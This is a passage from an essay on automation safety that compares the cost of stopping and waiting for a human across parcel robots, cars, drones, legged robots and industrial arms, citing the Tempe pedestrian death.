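The findings about reaction time apply less widely. A parcel robot that cannot choose between two boxes can stop and wait as long as necessary for an operator. This is not a safe option for a car at 75 mph, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is the same hazard that the Ford hit. Drones and two-legged robots are closer to cars, since they may fall if they cut their power. Car drivers also usually have little training in supervising automation, and the people they endanger, such as the woman in Tempe, had not agreed to be part of the team.

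Stopping an industrial arm is usually safe, and the danger is that it restarts while someone is inside the fence. A maintenance worker therefore needs to be certain that the robot cannot move until they have left, whereas a driver needs early warning that they will have to intervene.
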